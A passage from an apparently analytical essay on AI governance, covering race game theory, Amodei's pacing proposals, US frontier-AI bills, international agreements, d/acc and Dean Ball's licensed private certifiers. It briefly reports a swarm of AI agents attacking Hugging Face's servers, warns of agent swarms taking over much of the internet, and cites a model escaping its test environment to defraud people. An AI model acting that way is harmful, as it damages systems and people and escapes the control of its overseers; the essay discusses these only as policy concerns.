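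But if racing alone is worth 12 points instead of 7, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the companies' position. Trust is no longer enough to prevent a race, but a fine of 3 points for racing would turn the game back into a stag hunt. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a value closer to 12. People who expect a badly controlled AI to hurt its owner as well as everyone else would choose 7. Public rules could help in both cases, since inspectors give developers a reason to trust each other and regulators can fine those that race.

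Some mistakes are also irreversible. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of doing good worth 100 and a 10% chance of doing damage worth 1,000. Releasing it at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If waiting a year loses 5 in value but reveals whether the model is harmful, waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. But if the developer could withdraw a bad model after only 20 of damage, releasing at once would be worth 88, slightly more than waiting. Accelerationists are right that trial and error is often the most efficient way to learn, provided that people survive the errors and can correct them.

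A delay is only worthwhile if people learn something from it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom makes a similar argument for delaying after AGI arrives, but Amodei thinks a delay would already be useful.

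### A national regulator

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, asked the US government only to back international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI research. It didn't specify those methods or say how fast was too fast. The letter attracted attention mostly because of its signatories, who included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief science officer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

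The signatories agreed more on the problem than on how to solve it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in September and gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, no worse behaved but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at that timeframe, so it is best treated as an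 insider's guess.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

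By the end of November, Amodei was calling for laws based on five principles, which he lists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase would describe the restrictions of June 2026 fairly well. The embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

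The other two principles concern speed. One is a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic has set itself only 14 days. Even a 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, the delay would be 15 days. If it would double their speed, the delay would be 45 days. The rule would therefore work roughly like a speed limit, with little effect on steady progress and more on sudden jumps.

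The last principle would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. It is the most ambitious of the five and the hardest to write into law, because a regulator would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't game. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but developers could still advance faster by finding better algorithms.

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had introduced a ban on superintelligence in September.

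| Proposal | Who examines the models | What it would do about release | What it would do about speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan's revision) | Independent organisations | Let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Require approval before release | No direct limit |
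| SAFE AI Act (draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Require models to meet government safety standards | Let CAISI limit growth in capabilities or in inputs |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new cabinet-level agency | Require federal approval for advanced systems | Pause advanced development until rules exist, and ban superintelligence permanently |

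None of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws. This is a big change from July, when the first version of FRONTIER appeared. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's revision. SAFE is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican backer, Maloy.

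Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If it passed in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028, a year after the latest date Amodei guessed for dangerous swarms. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but an official who used them before testing began would have little evidence to go on. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. The bills may never take effect, because Trump would probably veto them and an override takes two thirds of both houses.

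Sanders and Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence, which goes well beyond slowing AI development. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several current employees of AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course.

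The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weakness. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably meet that test, and the libertarian magazine *Reason* claimed in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but developers who risk prison would want to know in advance whether it covers their systems.

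Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. To address the fear that China will catch up, he proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe will find this inadequate, because going slower would only delay a disaster. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

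### An international agreement

A national regulator can't do much about a developer in another country. China offered its own solution at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published the Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with thirteen points about cooperation between governments.

The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compares the two plans in short pieces by researchers at the Washington think tank. The White House plan covered everything from domestic industry to exports, and Kenton Thibaut, one of the researchers, found that it treated other countries mostly as customers or obstacles. Li concentrated on governance, standards and norms. China wants more of this work to go through the United Nations and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

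China has also spent years persuading developing countries to vote with it in UN bodies. Chinese companies support this diplomacy with their products. Huawei, for example, sells governments a complete "AI in a Box", and such packages often come with cheap financing and training in Chinese approaches to regulation. China is seeking influence through both votes and sales, while the Action Plan relies mainly on sales. Thibaut doubted that the State Department had enough experienced staff left to compete in the meetings.

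Most of the Atlantic Council's researchers want America to do better against China, and their account of Chinese motives reflects that. But they identify a problem for anyone who hopes that governments will protect the public. China's plan emphasises national sovereignty, which in practice gives governments more control over data and technology. Iria Puyosa, one of the researchers, reports that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America often oppose Chinese-influenced data rules because they fear surveillance. The plan also does not call for slower AI development. Li presented AI as a driver of economic development, and a government could support all of his aims while building as fast as possible.

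On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out his proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

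The G20 is a sensible place to try this because both America and China belong to it. But it cannot enforce what its members sign, and almost any government could promise to keep humans in control without changing what its companies do. Disclosing incidents would be more useful, since other governments would notice if a country kept reporting none. The United States refused to sign even a general statement in Paris in 2025. Burnham has also made less progress at home. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles first.

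America and China have at least agreed on a small measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House decided to establish it after a Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed the decision. The hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it gives the two players in the stag hunt a way to communicate.

### A citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang doubt that governments and companies can provide the trust a slowdown needs by themselves. Evaluators inside a company can report whether it is keeping to an agreed pace. But if the company hires the evaluators and chooses the risk thresholds, its rivals have little reason to believe the results, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs both a method of checking and a witness that all sides find credible. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity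 of humanity and is independent of developers and national governments.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose members by lottery, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several weekends and make recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In 2021 campaigners and researchers organised a worldwide assembly of 100 people to discuss climate change and presented its conclusions at the UN conference in Glasgow, with little visible effect on the negotiations.

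The Irish assembly suggests that ordinary people can deal with a hard subject, but enforcement would be harder for a world assembly, which would not have a parliament and a referendum behind it as the Irish one did. Its members could say what pace of AI development they would accept, but a government would still have to impose it.

Allocating seats by population would also cause problems. In a 100-member assembly that matched the world's population, China and India would have about 17 seats each and the United States would have four. American accelerationists would hardly accept its decisions as a reason to slow down, and many people would doubt whether the Chinese members could speak freely. Still, an assembly comes closer than any developer or regulator to what Haggstrom asked for, the consent of the people who would bear the risk.

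### What voters think

Until somebody organises such an assembly, polls are the best evidence of what the public wants. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, which reported the Quinnipiac figure in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

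Accelerationists can't plausibly claim that Americans have consented to the present pace. But survey respondents can agree that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. They might answer differently if asked about paying more for AI or waiting another year for a new cancer drug. Opinion also varies by country. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. A world assembly might therefore choose a faster pace than an American one.

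Elections are a harder test, because voters weigh AI against other issues. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, whose writers openly favour stronger AI laws, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. The result was a setback for well-funded groups such as Leading the Future.

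The same analysis found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Those concerns are grounds for regulating AI, but they don't show that voters support a 90-day wait between models. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI", which is probably as much as the result shows.

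### Who should write the rules

Accelerationists object that the loudest advocate of regulation is one of the companies that would be regulated. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei wanted the government to impose his proposals on all frontier companies, and that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the same term he had used for earlier plans.

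Some of the best evidence for their suspicion comes from a supporter of strict rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, so companies could choose the least demanding one. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that owed no deference to either the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. It would also have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI without giving the department power to set standards for safe models.

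This shows a company looking after its own interests, but not in the way Sacks describes. A bootlegger in Yandle's sense wants strict rules that keep competitors out, and Anthropic's draft would have excluded almost nobody. It would mainly have protected Anthropic from the government. Wanting that protection is understandable after the export ban in June and the Pentagon's designation, but the draft would have made a poor safety law.

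Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's November essay is stricter than the draft in several ways. He wants the government to license testers or do the testing itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. So he accepts the product liability that Sacks demanded, but thinks it isn't enough on its own. Public criticism seems to have improved the proposal, which is a good reason for critics to continue.

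Many people with no AI company to protect want even stricter rules, and their arguments don't depend on Amodei's views. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and others in asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws.

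Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to decide the response. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf expects the company to revise any proposal that gets in its way.

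Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the law requires it and can punish a bank that obstructs them. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf argues that an evaluator who does similar work in the same office for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Matching the salary would leave evaluators dependent on funders who have a stake in the company.

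He overstates his case when he writes that Amodei believes the industry can regulate itself effectively. Even in September, Amodei wanted governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) also quotes Amodei admitting a limit to Anthropic's own safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

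Whatever Amodei believes, pay remains a problem, but governments have dealt with it before. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, charges the banks fees and uses the money to employ its own examiners, whom it can pay more than ordinary civil servants. The banks can't choose their examiners or withhold the fees if they dislike a report. An AI regulator could work the same way, and SAFE already provides for government evaluators inside companies. The regulator would still struggle to match a $400,000 starting salary, so some of its best people would leave for the industry, as bank examiners do.

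## Defensive accelerationism and licensed private standard-setters

Vitalik Buterin and Dean Ball both want precautions against dangerous AI, but neither wants a single agency to set them. An AI regulator modelled on bank supervision would have a great deal of power over one industry, and that power would pass to whoever won the next election. Buterin would speed up technologies that protect people, so that their safety depends less on who is in charge. Ball would have the government license several private bodies to write safety standards and let developers choose among them.

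### Technologies that favour defence

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to Andreessen's manifesto, published a month earlier, and accepts much of it. Buterin notes that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars look small on a chart of it, and he thinks delaying technology by a decade would do enormous harm. But he cares about the direction of progress as well as its speed, and he doesn't expect profit-maximising companies to find the right direction automatically.

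The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others). Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, asked for tools that are better at protecting people than at hurting them, and that don't assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". These tools therefore must not make people rely on a central authority.

Air filters pass easily. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 2.5 others, and filters in public buildings reduce that to 1.5. Cheap air monitors then warn people when the virus is in a room. If 60% of people respond by wearing masks or staying at home, and they pass on 60% fewer infections, the figure falls to

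1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

and the outbreak shrinks, because each case now leads to less than one more. Nobody can attack a neighbour with an air filter, and no government needs to know who is ill.

An AI model that finds flaws in software is much harder to classify, because a hospital can use it to find and fix weaknesses and a criminal can use it to break in. The security entrepreneur Casey Ellis thinks criminals gain more. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) describes attackers who can try a known flaw on tens of thousands of targets over lunch, while airports still run Windows XP because other software depends on it. Buterin is more hopeful, pointing to better methods for proving mathematically that a program does what it should and for isolating programs so that a break-in can't spread.

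Both could be right about different organisations. Suppose an attacker needs two days to exploit a new flaw and the software's maker needs five to publish a repair. A hospital that takes another 30 days to install the repair is exposed for 33 days, but one that installs it automatically is exposed for three. So the balance between attack and defence depends on how well people maintain their computers as well as on the AI. Developers can help defenders by giving them a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But then somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and Buterin distrusts that kind of central power.

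### Bostrom's older version

Buterin's idea owes a lot to Nick Bostrom, who introduced "differential technological development" in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reproduces the original passage. Bostrom doubted that any ban on a commercially valuable technology could stop it completely, so he wanted people to try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Vaccines, for example, should come before new biological weapons.

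Bostrom wanted to slow offence as well as speed up defence. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post about funding such work, observes that Buterin puts more weight on speeding up defence. Buterin also calls for decentralisation. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, and he thought that advances which help attack and defence equally could still be good if responsible countries made them. Buterin's followers could not agree with that, though national accelerationists could.

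Bostrom's list of technologies to promote also included superintelligence, because it might help people control dangerous nanotechnology. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology and risk, suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence defensive. In 2002, many researchers worried about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and the list may simply have reflected those concerns.

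### Nielsen's objections

The inventor of the category put superintelligence on the wrong side of it, or at least on a side that most people who use the category now reject, so others will make similar mistakes. Nielsen gives more examples. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked purely defensive, but many analysts thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. A vaccine protects people, but a government can deny it to an enemy population. Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) that one person could carry out, while others see geoengineering as a defence against global warming.

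Buterin admits that some technologies could be both defensive and offensive. Nielsen's objection is more serious. He thinks the classification works best in obvious cases, such as fire-resistant building materials, where people least need it. Whether a technology that doesn't exist yet will reduce danger depends on who gets it first, what it costs and which institutions control it. He suggests that independent evaluators keep reassessing each line of work, which is reasonable, but d/acc then offers little guidance to someone deciding whether to train the next frontier model.

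In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, an earlier response to the 2023 essay, Nielsen (2023) asks who would pay for safety that also protects people who don't buy it. He notes that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

Buterin's favourite answer is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations. A project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

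where each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, it gets $100 and the sponsor pays nothing. The method rewards projects that benefit many people, but Buterin concedes that it can turn into a popularity contest, and that software nobody sees gets no money however much depends on it. He has since tried asking jurors simpler questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and using AI models to extend their answers to projects they haven't judged. None of this tells anyone where a sponsor would find enough money to filter the air of every school.

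Nielsen also worries about who ends up in control. Buterin expects open-source software to spread power, but Nielsen points out that in practice he has to accept what the makers of his open-source web browser give him, even though he could in principle rewrite it. AI may reduce this problem by writing the code for him, but he would still need the skill to specify what he wanted.

His most serious objection concerns what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways of destroying civilisation that nobody has discovered yet. If none exist, d/acc seems sensible to him. If some do, people might be safe only as long as nobody discovers them, and a philosophy of building faster offers no way to avoid discovering them.

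### Liability and a brake on computing

AI safety researchers replied to Buterin's first essay that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, too soon for defensive technology to catch up, so governments would also have to slow dangerous AI. Buterin took this argument seriously but remained wary of regulation. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster.

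He therefore preferred liability, starting with the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold developers and companies that offer models as a service liable. His most unusual proposal is to make the owners of computers liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause catastrophic harm. Under this rule, if OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's servers for an attack of that size in July 2026, Hugging Face would have owed damages alongside OpenAI. Owners know whether they have installed their security updates, and nobody else can install them, which is a reason to hold them liable even though it seems harsh on a victim.

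If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures every week, each from a different international body, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could exempt its army. Home computers would be unaffected. In December 2025, when Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, Buterin replied that a "pause button" for later use would be better than slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025).

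The brake would take years to become useful, because existing machines don't have the chip. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, all new hardware had the chip and the old hardware kept running, it would take more than three years before switching off the new machines cut the total by 90%. The brake would also give each of the three bodies the power to halt the machines on its own by refusing to sign, and a halt would stop hospitals' AI as well as armies'.

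Dean Ball dislikes controls on chips for other reasons. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that they encourage rival countries to make their own chips. Buterin's all-or-nothing brake fails if China's chips run without signatures. Ball also estimated that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, developers would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about 17 months and a 99% cut in just under three years, although having fewer machines to experiment on would probably slow those improvements. Buterin himself calls both liability and the brake stopgaps that allow time for better defences.

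Buterin's latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is about who should use that time. It responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a "Plan C" in which companies that care about safety race ahead, pause together when AI becomes truly dangerous, and work on making it safe until their rivals have almost caught up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as the cruder argument that America must win, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys build the dangerous thing first. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his fear that several laboratories would each follow such a plan and treat the others as threats.

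EconoTimes also reports that he would instead release model weights, spread defences widely, use cryptographic checks and have several countries share oversight. Open weights fit his dislike of concentrated power better than they fit his test for defence, because attackers can download them too.

### Ball's licensed regulators

Ball published his framework in April 2025, around the time he joined the White House, where he became the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan. He shares the plan's impatience with delay and writes that in AI "every month matters". But he also thinks that frontier AI could do grave harm, and that neither a single regulator nor the courts would cope well with it. The scheme works like this:

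1. A legislature sets up a commission. The federal version would include officials such as the director of NIST, alongside members whom Congress and the president appoint, ideally from outside government.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that can show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
3. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. A developer can choose one of the bodies or stay out altogether, and the body it chooses audits it every year.
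4. Victims can no longer sue a certified developer in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
5. A body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks its standards. The commission regularly reviews the bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection.

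The commission would have no broad power to make rules. Ball expects the private bodies to focus on preventing injury and property loss. They might require developers to check training data for hidden vulnerabilities, make models harder to jailbreak, and watch for criminal use. He wants them to examine whole companies, including models used only internally, because developers update their models almost weekly and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date.

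The protection doesn't cover developers that behave recklessly or deceitfully, or a developer's own accidents, and it doesn't affect civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball's example of such an accident is a model that escapes from its testing environment and starts defrauding people. Under this exclusion, OpenAI would still have been liable for what its agents did to Hugging Face.

Ball defends protecting developers from misuse claims by comparing AI to the telephone network. Fraudsters use telephones, but their victims can't sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence has even more uses than a telephone, so a company that had to pay for every misuse would be paying for a large share of human wrongdoing. He adds that only about half the money from American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

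The comparison with telephones is only partly fair. A phone company carries a criminal's voice, but an AI model may supply the plan and carry it out, and its developer can train it to refuse. The vaccine programme differs too, because it pays claims from a tax on vaccines. Ball proposes no such fund, so someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a certified AI model could sue only the fraudster. He does allow for weaker protection for developers. For instance, it could stop at $500 million of damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

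How many developers join depends on how much they fear being sued. A developer that expects to pay $40 million a year in misuse claims will spend $15 million on certification. If courts rarely hold developers liable for what users do, its expected claims might be only $5 million, and it will stay out. Stronger liability law, which Sacks and many Democrats want for other reasons, would therefore make Ball's offer more attractive.

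### Would developers choose the laxest certifier?

Ball wants several private bodies because he expects competition among them to keep the cost of rules down and to reveal better ways of regulating, including ways that use AI. He took much of this from a paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. But a developer may prefer a lenient certifier. If a lenient certifier saves it $20 million a year in testing and the legal protection is worth $100 million, the developer comes out ahead unless that choice raises the yearly chance of losing the protection by more than 20 percentage points.

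Credit rating agencies show how this can go wrong. From 1975, American regulators officially recognized certain agencies and wrote their ratings into financial rules, while the companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that more competition didn't help. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings of its two larger rivals became more generous and less informative.

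Ball's main safeguard is a collective penalty. Every client of a failed certifier would lose its legal protection, whereas companies that had shopped for good ratings kept the money they had raised when a rating agency failed. The penalty gives careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients, but the threat weakens as more developers join the same body. If one certifier covered all the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, and a commission might be unwilling to do it. In 2015 American regulators barred Standard & Poor's from rating one type of mortgage bond for a year, but none of the three big rating agencies has ever lost its official recognition.

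The commission would also struggle to tell a lax certifier from an efficient one. Thousands of bonds default in a bad year, but AI disasters should be rare. If good certification keeps the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and lax certification lets it rise to 3%, a lax certifier still has an 86% chance of going five years without one. Hadfield and Clark would have governments set the results that private regulators must achieve. Ball would wait for more data on harm before setting such targets, so at first the commission would have to judge the quality of the audits.

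A commission could remove much of the temptation by assigning AI certifiers at random and paying them from a central fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual, while others were assigned one at random, paid from such a fund. Researchers also rechecked some of the assigned auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. But random assignment would stop developers from choosing their certifiers, and Ball relies on that choice to produce better regulation.

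Ball also warns that the people best able to inspect AI companies will often have worked for them and may still own their shares. He suggests making them sell the shares, barring recent industry employees from the certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

California considered the scheme in 2025, when state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. The bill would have let the attorney general license private bodies and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was then a fellow, supported it, but it didn't pass that year. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 let evaluators certify themselves and lacked the commission that Ball calls the heart of his proposal. Few developers would volunteer for inspection without protection from lawsuits. Amodei's November plan offers no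 such protection, but it would make inspection compulsory.

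## Whether the largest AI industry sets the standards

Ball's commission, Amodei's regulator and Buterin's three signatories could choose standards for AI, but people outside their reach might ignore those standards. The White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the standards regardless of what others write. The evidence partly supports this. A country that leads in building AI has an advantage in creating de facto standards, although it can lose that advantage within a year or two. Its values also spread, mostly as default settings that others can change. It has far less power over the technical standards that committees publish, and foreign governments with large markets can impose safety standards on its companies.

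### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how one technology shuts out another. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines two technologies, A and B, and equal numbers of two kinds of buyer, one of which prefers A and the other B. They arrive in random order, choose once and keep what they chose. What a buyer gets from a technology is

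payoff = personal preference + bonus × number of earlier adopters

The bonus covers the network effect from the health ministry example, and also the improvements that makers add as people use a technology.

Suppose an American AI model, A, competes with a Chinese one, B. Half the buyers value A at 10 points and B at 6, the other half value them the other way round, and each earlier buyer of a model adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone buys the model they prefer. But if A gets five buyers ahead by chance, the next buyer who prefers B would get 6 + 5 = 11 points from A and 10 from B, counting only A's extra buyers, and so buys A. Everyone afterwards also buys A, and its lead keeps growing. It takes 25 buyers on average for one model to get five ahead, and the two models are equally likely to do so first. If B's supporters preferred it by 9 points instead of 4, A would need a lead of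 ten while B still needed five, and A would win only a third of the time.

The technology that becomes the standard may be the worse one. Suppose all buyers initially value A at 10 points and B at 8, but each purchase of A raises its value to later buyers by 1 point, while each purchase of B raises its value by 2. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. The eleventh gets 20 points, but would have got 28 if the first ten had chosen B. A government could have made B win at the start with a subsidy worth just over 2 points, but by the eleventh buyer it would need more than 12. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) likewise concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo a lock-in. This is the best argument for the White House's export programme and for running it quickly. Technology companies have long believed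 the theory. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former Sun Microsystems executive, as saying that Sun launched its Java software on Arthur's ideas.

This result depends mostly on two assumptions, that buyers never switch and that the bonus never stops growing. If the bonus stopped at 3 points, buyers who prefer B could get at most 9 from A, so they would stay with B and both models would survive. Arthur's paper allows for this. Other economists doubt that markets often get stuck with something inferior. A sceptical survey on FindLaw would limit the term "lock-in" to cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching isn't expensive. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which remained the standard despite a rival layout that was reportedly 35% faster. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis traced that figure and found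 weak evidence for it, some of it from the rival layout's inventor.

### The internet, mobile phones and a charging cable

In 1977 ISO began work on a complete set of rules for communication between computers, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). European governments backed it, and from 1990 the US government required its own agencies to buy equipment that supported it. Universities, meanwhile, were using TCP/IP, a simpler set of protocols funded by the US Defense Department and included free with a popular version of the Unix operating system. Each university that adopted TCP/IP gave others more reason to do the same. In 1995 the US government dropped its OSI requirement.

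Accelerationists can fairly claim TCP/IP's success as a victory for working products over committees. It gives less support to the claim that the largest industry sets the standards, because TCP/IP also displaced the networking system of IBM, by far the biggest computer company. America also gained little control over what other people did with the protocols. Anyone could use them without permission, and China built its internet censorship on top of them.

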